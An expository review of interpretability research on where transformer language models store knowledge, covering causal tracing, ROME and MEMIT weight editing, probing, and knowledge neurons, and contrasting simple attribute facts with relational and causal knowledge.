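# Where language models represent relational and causal knowledge, compared with simple facts about entities

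## What does it mean to ask where a model stores what it knows?

Knowledge localization is the search for where a trained language model stores a given piece of knowledge. It is part of interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A language model learns to predict how text continues by training on very large collections of writing, and it can then produce correct statements about cities, chemistry, people and much else. Researchers in this field say, roughly, that a model knows a fact if it reliably gives the right answer across different ways of asking. Nobody enters the facts one by one, and no table inside the model lists them, so researchers have to look for them by experiment.

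Knowing which parts of the network to change or inspect would help a developer correct an outdated fact, remove dangerous information or check what a model represents as true. Most research on model editing so far concerns simple facts about named things. According to *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), this is because such facts are the easiest to test, since each has a clear unit to intervene on, a target output and established metrics. Researchers do not yet know whether the patterns found for these facts extend to other kinds of knowledge.

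### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents*, an introduction for non-specialists (Barolo, 2026). The model then maps each token to an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At this point, "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about a river as in a sentence about a deposit. The model's layers then change the vector step by step using the surrounding words, so the two instances of "bank" end up with very different representations.

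The vector at a token position, as it passes through the layers, is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated it as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

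The term $h_0$ is the starting embedding, and each layer $k$ adds one contribution from its attention heads and one from its MLP layer. (The formula omits a rescaling step.) Because the contributions add up, a researcher can separate the final vector into what each component supplied, and information written early can persist in the stream even when no later component uses it.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to later ones. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the next word depends on a name several positions back, and only attention can carry anything across that gap. Each head computes a weighting over the positions up to the current one, then adds a weighted mixture of what it extracted from them. An MLP layer processes each token position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies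 by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

An MLP layer's neurons are its intermediate values, which usually far outnumber the entries of the residual stream. Barez and colleagues draw a rough distinction between attention, which moves and combines information across positions, and MLP layers, which transform it and often retrieve facts.

The matrices consist of weights, which are numbers learned during training that then stay the same for every input. Activations are the values the network computes for a particular text, such as the residual stream at the word "Tower", and they last only as long as the computation needs them. Whatever a model retains from its training must therefore be in its weights. Many experiments examine activations instead, because researchers can match an activation with the text that produced it, while a single weight has no evident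 meaning. Such an experiment can show where a fact appears during a computation without showing which weights put it there.

### Attributes, relations and explanations

The location of the Eiffel Tower is an attribute fact, meaning that it gives one property of one entity. Databases store such facts as triples, in this case (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, define a knowledge base as a set of entities $E$, a set of relation types $R$ and a collection of triples $(s, r, o) \in E \times R \times E$, where $s$ is the subject and $o$ the object. Triples are convenient for testing because a researcher can turn one into a sentence, leave out the object and check whether the model ranks the right word near the top. One of the earliest tests of this kind, LAMA, drew mainly on two existing knowledge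 bases. Good scores on LAMA did not settle what the models knew, because the accuracy of BERT, an early transformer, dropped steeply when researchers added negations or irrelevant statements to the prompts.

Relational knowledge is what a model knows about a relation itself, across the many entities it links. For "capital of", this includes that the relation runs from a city to a country, that Nairobi stands to Kenya as Paris stands to France, and that the capital need not be the largest city. A model could in principle have memorized every capital as a separate item and have nothing inside it that corresponds to the relation. It could also represent the relation well and lack the capital of some rarely mentioned country. (Safavi and Koutra use "relational knowledge" more broadly, for anything that a knowledge base of triples can hold.)

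Explanatory knowledge is knowledge of why or how something happens. For example, iron rusts because it reacts with oxygen in the presence of water. Someone who understands this can answer new questions. They can work out that an iron nail won't rust in dry air or in water without oxygen, and that paint protects a hull by keeping air and water off the metal.

A single triple such as (oxygen, causes, rust) captures very little of how iron rusts. It leaves out the water, the steps of the reaction and what would happen if something changed. Adding (water, causes, rust) makes matters worse in one respect, because the two triples read like separate causes, each enough alone, when rusting needs both. A longer list of triples could record more of the chemistry, but the explanation would depend on how they combine, which a test that checks them one at a time would miss.

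An older distinction, between encyclopedic and commonsense knowledge bases, is similar to this one but not the same. Encyclopedic knowledge bases, such as Wikidata, store facts about typed and disambiguated entities. Commonsense knowledge bases, such as ConceptNet and ATOMIC, mostly use free phrases instead of fixed entities, so one could contain an entry like (iron left in the rain, causes, rust). The looser wording allows for causes, but each entry still has three slots. Safavi and Koutra point out that a fixed scheme of entities and relations limits what a knowledge base can express, and that language models can sometimes express knowledge without one. Without a fixed scheme, researchers have to decide what counts as a model having the knowledge. Studies in Safavi and Koutra's review that set different standards for what a model should know reached different conclusions about whether it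 did.

### Readable, used, changeable

Knowledge is localized if it is confined to a small part of the network. Researchers have used "localized" in at least three senses, each of which requires a different kind of evidence.

In the representational sense, knowledge is localized if someone can read it from a small part of the network. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. A researcher runs many sentences about landmarks through the model, records the activations at one place, and trains the probe to predict each landmark's country. High accuracy on landmarks outside the training set is evidence that the information is present there. Some of that accuracy may come from the probe memorizing its training data, so careful researchers also train it on random labels and subtract that score. If a probe scores 90 percent on the real labels and 85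 percent on random ones, it provides very little evidence. Even a good probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues stress that the probe may pick up a correlated property, or information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

In the causal sense, knowledge is localized if intervening on a small part of the network changes how the model expresses it. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run. A researcher might process "The Colosseum is in the city of", save one layer's output, insert it while the model processes the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and see whether "Rome" gains on "Paris". For a set of components $S$ and an input $x$, the effect is

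$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{h}_S$ is the inserted activation, and $M$ is a score such as the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". Ablation is the blunter version: the researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average, and observes what the model can no longer do. It tests whether the component is necessary. To test whether a set of components is sufficient, the researcher keeps its activations intact and corrupts the rest. By Barez and colleagues' account, few sets of components are small, necessary and sufficient at once, and those that researchers identify typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour. An ablation without effect is also weak evidence that a component was idle, since another may have supplied the same information.

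Knowledge is localized in the editable sense if someone can change it by altering the weights in a small part of the network. For example, weight editing can modify one matrix in one MLP layer so that the model answers "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. A good edit still works when the question is rephrased, and it doesn't change the model's answers about other facts, such as the location of the Louvre. A successful edit shows that the chosen weights can control the answer, but not that they stored the original fact.

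A hypothetical case shows the difference. Suppose a twelve-layer model completes the Eiffel Tower sentence with "Paris", and MLP layers 4 and 5 each write the city into the residual stream at the word "Tower", either of which is enough for the right answer. A probe on the output of layer 4 alone recovers the city almost every time, so the fact is localized there in the representational sense. Ablating either layer alone doesn't change the answer, because the other still supplies the city. The answer disappears only when both are ablated, so no single layer is necessary. Now an engineer alters MLP layer 9, which had played no part in the original answer, so that it adds a strong signal for "Rome" whenever the stream carries the Eiffel Tower. The model then answers "Rome" in every wording and its other answers stay the same, so the fact is editable at a layer that did not store it.

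Real networks show similar splits. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model, represents a conversation partner's expertise, which it had to infer from the partner's writing style. A probe classified expertise into four levels with an accuracy of 0.79 at layer 8, but its accuracy fell to near chance (0.25) by layer 40. They then took pairs of dialogues that differed only in one participant's expertise and added the difference in activations to the residual stream, one layer at a time. On a scale where 1 means the whole difference reaches a readout at the last layer, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40.

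Some of that rise is expected because a change made close to the readout has fewer layers in which to fade. The readout was also a probe, placed in the half of the network where probes performed poorly. But late patches changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none, and this difference is harder to attribute to the readout. The result comes from one model and 28 synthetic dialogues.

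*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports evidence against a general rule that models encode information in early layers and use it in later ones. When the model compared the sizes of numbers, early layers influenced the comparison, while late layers held a well-ordered representation of magnitude that had no measurable effect on it. The patching moved activations along a single direction, so it could have missed a late layer that used magnitude in a more complicated form.

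Causal and editable localization can also differ, and how much depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared causal tracing scores with the success of edits at the same layers in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that corrupts part of the input and restores single activations. The correlation between tracing scores and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream still worked in layers where the tracing scores had already declined. Other localization methods agreed with causal tracing on Dream, so a faulty tracing procedure probably doesn't explain the low correlation.

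### Units, budgets and wording

A claim of localization means little unless it specifies the type of unit, such as neurons, attention heads, whole layers or directions in activation space, and a limit on how many units it allows. In the invented model, the fact fails the causal test when the limit is one layer and passes when it is two. Limits in different units are hard to compare. Llama-3.3-70B has roughly 70 billion weights across 80 layers, so a single layer contains more than 800 million weights. The choice of unit can even reverse the conclusion, since a property that looks scattered across thousands of neurons may correspond to one direction in activation space.

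*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, shows that the result can depend on how many attention heads are patched. One head in layer 11 represented the structure of the demographic groups faithfully, but patching it alone never produced a significant shift in the right direction. Patching all 32 heads of the layer together, at the token that names the identity, moved the model's output toward the target group's true distribution in 59 percent of trials for combinations of age and political party. The effect is small, but a study limited to one head would have missed it.

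A statement like "the fact is in layer 16" is also incomplete without the prompt that produced it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring and editing facts in transformers, applied causal tracing to three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower's location. It identified layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle's location in Seattle, the layer also changed with the phrasing, between 18 and 14. These are only a handful of examples, but they are enough to show that the layer identified can depend on the wording.

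Different phrasings of a question about an attribute fact share an answer, but questions that draw on the same explanation can have different answers. For example, the same explanation of rusting helps answer why iron rusts, whether a nail rusts in dry air and what paint does for a hull. A researcher who wants to locate that explanation must first decide which of these questions count as expressing it.

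## How does a model recall a simple attribute of an entity?

To complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in", a model has to combine the name at the start of the prompt, the relation that follows it, and an association between the tower and its city. The prompt doesn't contain that association, so it must come from the model's weights. The model predicts the next word at the last position, "in", and either "Paris" or "France" would be correct.

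Researchers worked out most of the standard account between 2020 and 2024, relying heavily on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). Both models are small and old by current standards, so the layer numbers and percentages measured in them may not apply to newer models.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

Without its bias terms, the formula for an MLP layer is equivalent to a sum over neurons:

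$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

Here $k_i$ is the row of $W_1$ for neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is the matching column of $W_2$. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading each neuron as a small memory. Its key $k_i$ responds to a pattern in the input, and the neuron then adds its value $v_i$ to the residual stream. In an idealized case, the stream at "Tower" already carries a direction for the whole name. One neuron's key matches that direction, and its value adds directions for Paris, France and iron.

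*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) illustrates the same account with Michael Jordan. The first matrix combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into one feature, and the second retrieves basketball and the Chicago Bulls. But the paper also points out that combining inputs and retrieving stored outputs are mathematically equivalent descriptions of any matrix multiplication. The formula alone therefore doesn't show that MLP layers store facts.

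Geva, Schuster and colleagues looked for evidence in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys and gave annotators the 25 passages that activated each key most strongly. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of them were topics, such as television shows. The link between keys and values was much weaker. In the first ten layers, the word a value promoted most almost never matched the word following the passage that most strongly activated its key. In the upper layers, the two matched up to 3.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.0004 percent by chance.

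Even on this view, a fact may be spread across several neurons. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing to find which activations matter when a model recalls a fact. The method runs the model on the same prompt three times. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower sentence normally, and the researcher saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the name, which obscures which landmark the sentence is about and makes "Paris" less likely. The restored run repeats the corrupted run, except that the researcher puts the saved clean activation back at one layer and one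 position and lets the rest of the computation continue from there.

Let $P(o)$ be the probability of the correct object $o$ in the clean run and $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect of the noise, and the indirect effect of an activation $h$, are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{restored } h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

A large indirect effect means that this one activation carries much of what the noise destroyed.

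The study averaged these effects over 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 percent to 8.5 percent, a total effect that Meng, Bau and colleagues put at 18.6 points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring late activations at the last position also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from that position. The strong effect at the subject was new, and in the example it would occur at "Tower", before the model has processed "is located in".

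*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* then separated the contributions of MLP layers and attention. At the last subject token, MLP outputs had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last position, attention mattered more. These figures come from restoring ten consecutive layers at a time because, according to an appendix, restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect. The MLP result therefore applies to a stretch of about a fifth of the network rather than to a single layer.

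In a further test, Meng and colleagues kept the MLP outputs at the subject token corrupted while restoring the residual stream there. Restoring low layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers still did. This suggests that the MLP layers in between turn a representation of the name into information about the entity. They proposed that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject, that their outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and that attention copies the result to the last position. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well.

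### ROME and the linear memory

If a middle MLP layer stores associations, we should be able to write a new one into it. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) does this by changing $W$, the second matrix of one MLP layer. It treats the whole matrix as a linear memory. A key $k$ is now the full vector of neuron activations that enters $W$, and the value is the output $Wk$.

Suppose that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit to a set of keys and values, stacked as the columns of $K$ and $V$. Then $W$ minimizes $\|WK - V\|^2$, which requires

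$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

An editor wants a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns a chosen value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ and otherwise fits the old pairs as closely as possible. Adding the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ gives

$$\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Solving for $\hat W$, and then using the constraint to find $\Lambda$, produces the edit:

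$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The change is one column vector multiplied by one row vector, so it has rank one. Nobody knows a trained model's stored keys, but the formula needs only $C$, which ROME estimates (up to a scale factor that cancels) from activations on a sample of Wikipedia text.

To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME first computes a key $k_*$ by averaging the layer's neuron activations at "Tower" over 50 short random contexts. Gradient descent then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome" to the location prompt. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, to preserve the model's representation of what the tower is. The key depends only on the subject, while $v_*$ encodes both the relation and the new object. ROME writes "located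 in Rome" as a property of one entity, without using any separate representation of "located in".

The same formula shows what an edit does to other subjects. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(\hat W - W)k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

In the simplest case, $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, so the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two keys. If the Eiffel Tower has the key $(1, 0)$ and the Louvre has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, the cosine is 0.6. Suppose the two entries of a value are scores for Paris and Rome, and both landmarks start with the value $(1, 0)$. Changing the Eiffel Tower's value to $(0, 1)$ requires adding $(-1, 1)$. The Louvre's value receives 60 percent of that change and becomes $(0.4, 0.6)$, so the edit has moved the Louvre to Rome as well.

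The matrix $C$ is meant to limit this kind of damage. If $C$ were computed from exactly these two keys, the fraction would be zero and the Louvre would stay in Paris, because an edit can change the output for one key without changing the output for another that points in a different direction. A real layer may hold more associations than it has independent directions, and $C$ is only an estimate, so some spillover is likely.

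To test edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements with rephrased prompts and prompts about related subjects whose answers should stay the same. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model's text described him as the inventor of the first vaccine but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as before. In GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found its early peak, though *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later found that causal tracing does not identify the best layer to edit. ROME edits also work in only one direction and often don't update other facts that depend on the edited one. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its answer to a prompt for Seattle's iconic landmark.

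ROME also handles only one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. Instead of forcing each new association to hold exactly, MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over old and new associations together. For a layer with original matrix $W_0$, new keys $K_1$ and desired values $M_1$, the change is

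$$\Delta = (M_1 - W_0K_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ summarizes the old keys and carries a weight that sets how strongly to protect them. In the toy case, with $C_0$ equal to the identity and one new key of length 1, the edited subject would receive only half of the requested change. ROME would deliver all of it.

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the residual stream vector at the subject token in layer 8 that would make the model express the new fact. It then updates layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between that vector and the current one, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on, with layer 8 supplying the rest. It recomputes the activations after each update, so later layers can make up for earlier shortfalls.

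The table gives CounterFact results for GPT-J. Each figure is the percentage of tests in which the model preferred the desired answer, which is the new object for edited and rephrased prompts and the original object for related subjects. The single-edit and mass-edit tests used different samples.

| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
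| Fine-tuning, one edit | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| ROME, one edit | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| ROME, 10,000 edits | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the model's choices between the old and new objects were close to chance. MEMIT avoided this failure, but like ROME it works only with directional triples. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues list spatial and temporal reasoning, mathematical knowledge, procedural knowledge and even symmetric relations as outside its scope, so its success provides little evidence about explanatory knowledge.

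### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows where restoring an activation helps, but not how the model gets the city from "Tower" to the final "in". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in GPT-J and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, using about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each model, and identified three stages.

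In early layers, MLP outputs add many of the subject's attributes to its representation. These models process text from left to right, so the position at "Tower" cannot receive information from the later words "is located in". What the MLP layers retrieve at that position must therefore be useful for any question that could follow, such as one about the tower's city, material or designer.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues observed this enrichment by converting the residual stream at the last subject token into a ranking of the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The share of the top 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject rose through the layers to nearly half. Cancelling ten early MLP layers at this position reduced that share by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than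 30 percent.

Information about the relation then reaches the last position. Experiments showed this using attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the last position from attending to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent, and blocking it from attending to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60 percent. The effect of blocking the words outside the subject peaked in earlier layers. In the example, the final "in" would already carry something like "the answer is a location" by the time it draws information from "Tower".

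In the upper layers, attention heads extract the requested attribute from the subject's enriched representation. For 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last position had the final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. Just before extraction, the answer ranked around 1,000th on average in that representation, so the heads did more than copy the most prominent attribute.

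Some of the associations also appeared to be in the attention weights. In 30 percent of the GPT-2 extractions, Geva, Bastings and colleagues found a head whose matrices mapped the subject to the attribute, and these mappings were spread over 150 heads. This complicates the idea that MLP layers store facts and attention only moves them. The measurements are approximate, because converting an early activation into vocabulary words can misrepresent what it contains, and knockout can miss information that moved between positions in earlier layers.

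### Several contributions that add up

The three-stage account suggests that the relation selects one attribute from the enriched subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8b, using 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, then converts these scores to probabilities. Because the final residual stream is a sum, the researchers could estimate how much each component added directly to each score. For attention heads, they also separated the contribution of the subject's tokens from that of the relation's tokens.

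Four kinds of component contributed to the answer. Subject heads read attributes from the subject whatever the question, so one of them promoted "basketball" even for "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promoted many answers of the right type, such as various countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads did both. MLP layers at the last position also promoted many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

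For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model's three highest-ranked words were "France", "Belgium" and "Paris". The two wrong answers each match only part of the prompt, "Belgium" the relation, because it is a country, and "Paris" the subject, because the tower is there.

An invented example shows why adding the two contributions helps. Suppose that the subject adds 2 to the scores of "France" and "Paris", that the relation adds 2 to "France", "Belgium" and "Italy", and that no other words are possible. Either part alone leaves a tie, but together they give "France" a score of 4 and the other words 2 each, so "France" has a probability of about 71 percent.

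Someone searching for where the model recalls the fact may therefore find only the largest of several contributors. Chughtai and colleagues did not measure each mechanism's importance, and they describe the boundary around mixed heads as fuzzy. They found the same types of head in brief checks on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b. In preliminary results, relation heads seemed to depend more on the subject in larger models.

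The mechanisms also run only from subject to attribute, so training on "A is B" can strengthen the lookup of B from A without creating a lookup of A from B. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the reversal curse, the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail at "B is A".

### Facts in the embeddings

In a key-value memory, the MLP weights hold the facts, so the number of weights must grow with the number of facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proved that a transformer can instead store facts in its subject embeddings. The setting has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, with one attribute for each pair, or $NR$ facts in total. The construction divides each subject's embedding into $R$ blocks and puts the code for one attribute in each. For example, the Eiffel Tower's embedding would have one block for its city, one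 for its material and one for its designer. The MLP uses the relation in the prompt to let one block through and suppress the others.

A one-layer transformer of this kind needs an embedding dimension of $6R\log N + 1$ and a three-layer MLP whose width grows in proportion to $R \log N$. It can also replace the MLP with $R$ attention heads, each with $6 \log N$ dimensions, and a slightly larger embedding. For 4,096 subjects and eight relations, or 32,768 facts, the MLP version would need 577 embedding dimensions and the attention version would need eight heads of 72 dimensions each, using logarithms to base 2. The facts are stored in a lookup table of subject embeddings instead of in the MLP, but they still take up space because every subject needs its own long embedding and the total number of parameters is similar.

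Small transformers trained on random facts learned something close to this. With 4,096 subjects, models with trainable embeddings memorized all the facts at 128 dimensions, for every number of relations tested up to 16. When the embeddings were frozen at random values, memorizing the facts for 16 relations required 512 dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze a trained model, replaced all the facts with new random ones and calculated subject embeddings to encode them. The frozen MLP retrieved many of the new facts without further training, so it had learned a general way to select attributes.

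Models with 24 to 48 embedding dimensions were too small to store all their facts about 16 relations. In about four fifths of their errors, they gave an attribute of the right subject, but for the wrong relation.

Ablating the MLP in the theoretical construction would destroy recall of every fact, even though the MLP stores none of them. A strong causal effect in an MLP layer therefore doesn't prove that the layer stores the facts. In a deep model, the "embedding" could also be an intermediate representation that earlier layers build, as in the enrichment Geva, Bastings and colleagues observed. The theory would then describe how later layers select an attribute, but the earlier layers would still need to get the facts from their weights.

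### Evidence from newer models

Results from newer models support the broad division between an early site at the entity and a late site at the last position. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both sites in every language model it tested, with MLP layers and attention active at each. It also found that LLaVA-style models, which add vision to an existing language model, used only the late site when a picture supplied the entity. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sites for pictures as well as text. The early lookup therefore seems to depend on the entity being in a form the early layers can use.

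Evidence also supports subject enrichment. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on the last subject token in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. When the models knew a fact from a human-curated benchmark, the probes ranked the correct answer first among the whole vocabulary 53 to 55 percent of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would be correct 14 to 18 percent of the time. Probe accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through each network. These results are correlational, and the causal tests of the selection mechanism come only from the small synthetic models.

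Researchers still interpret MLP layers as key-value memories. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts.

MLP layers do not dominate the early site in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 correctly completed facts in each evaluation. GPT and LLaMA models showed the usual strong effects in early MLP layers. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention had the larger effect, concentrated around the fourth layer. But severing that attention, as Meng and colleagues had severed MLP layers, made little difference. Choe and colleagues concluded that severing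 had not suppressed attention enough. When they instead set the outputs of whole modules to zero, attention again appeared to contribute more than the MLP layers.

Early attention may matter in these models without storing the facts. Causal tracing corrupts the subject's name, and early attention gathers the name's tokens into one representation, so restoring its output could just identify the entity in the prompt. The traces of GPT-J had already shown some early attention effects of this kind. A test of whether early attention stores facts or only identifies the entity would have to leave the name intact and remove only the model's stored facts about the entity.

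## How well does the localized picture of attribute recall hold up?

Calling causal knowledge less localized than attribute facts assumes that attribute facts are localized. Causal tracing and ROME together provided good evidence that they are, because tracing singled out middle MLP layers at the subject's last token and editing those layers changed the model's answers. But if recalling the Eiffel Tower's city also takes many neurons and layers, the contrast with causal knowledge is smaller than it first appears.

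### Tracing scores and editing success

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing only on averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one through the model's 28 MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME to write a false answer into a single layer, repeated this at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved:

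$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - P_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Rome" from 2 to 98 percent scores about 0.98.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but the edits still worked. The average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

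Since almost every edit outside the last layer succeeded, tracing had little variation left to predict. Rephrased prompts left more, because the choice of layer explained just 27.9 percent of the variance, but tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points. Hase and colleagues found similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. The pattern also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

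One possible reason for the mismatch is that tracing recovers the true answer after noise has obscured the subject, while ROME writes in a false answer with the subject unobscured. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four more editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely. The table shows what percentage of the variance in rewrite scores the choice of layer explained, then how many percentage points tracing added.

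| Task | What the edit should do | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Produce a false answer | 94.7 + 0.1 | 77.5 + 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise obscures the subject | 29.4 + 1.5 | 75.1 + 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 85.7 + 0.0 | 69.8 + 0.2 |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 88.0 + 0.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 |
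| Fact Forcing | Produce the true answer despite noise on the subject | 42.2 + 0.3 | 63.4 + 3.2 |

Fact Forcing is the closest match to tracing and produced the strongest link, though only with fine-tuning. Fact Amplification has the same target but no noise, so Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noisy input. More surprisingly, tracing added at most 0.3 points on Fact Erasure for any of the four editing methods they tried, even though knowing where a fact is should help with erasing it.

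Defenders of causal tracing can reply that editing success and causal importance are different properties, so a mismatch between them doesn't refute localization in either the causal or the editable sense. Hase and colleagues accept this and credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token. They suggest that an edit to one layer can override what several other layers have accumulated.

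If we accept this reply, the success of ROME edits no longer counts as evidence for the localized picture. The case for that picture then depends much more on whether tracing and similar methods give stable results of their own.

### Knowledge neurons

Some researchers have made the much stronger claim that a handful of MLP neurons hold each fact. Damai Dai and colleagues called these knowledge neurons. To find them, they raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded along the way. They counted the neurons that scored high across many prompts for a fact as its knowledge neurons, and typically found two to five per fact.

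In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on the grammatical rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. In BERT, the search found the same neuron for 93 percent of the noun pairings with "this" and 75 percent of those with "that", and a single other neuron for all pairings with "these" or "those". Setting this plural neuron to zero also made other plural words less likely, such as "both" and "several", which the search had not used. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which is not restricted to plural nouns but occurs more often with them, so the neuron seems to track which words appear together rather than a rule of grammar.

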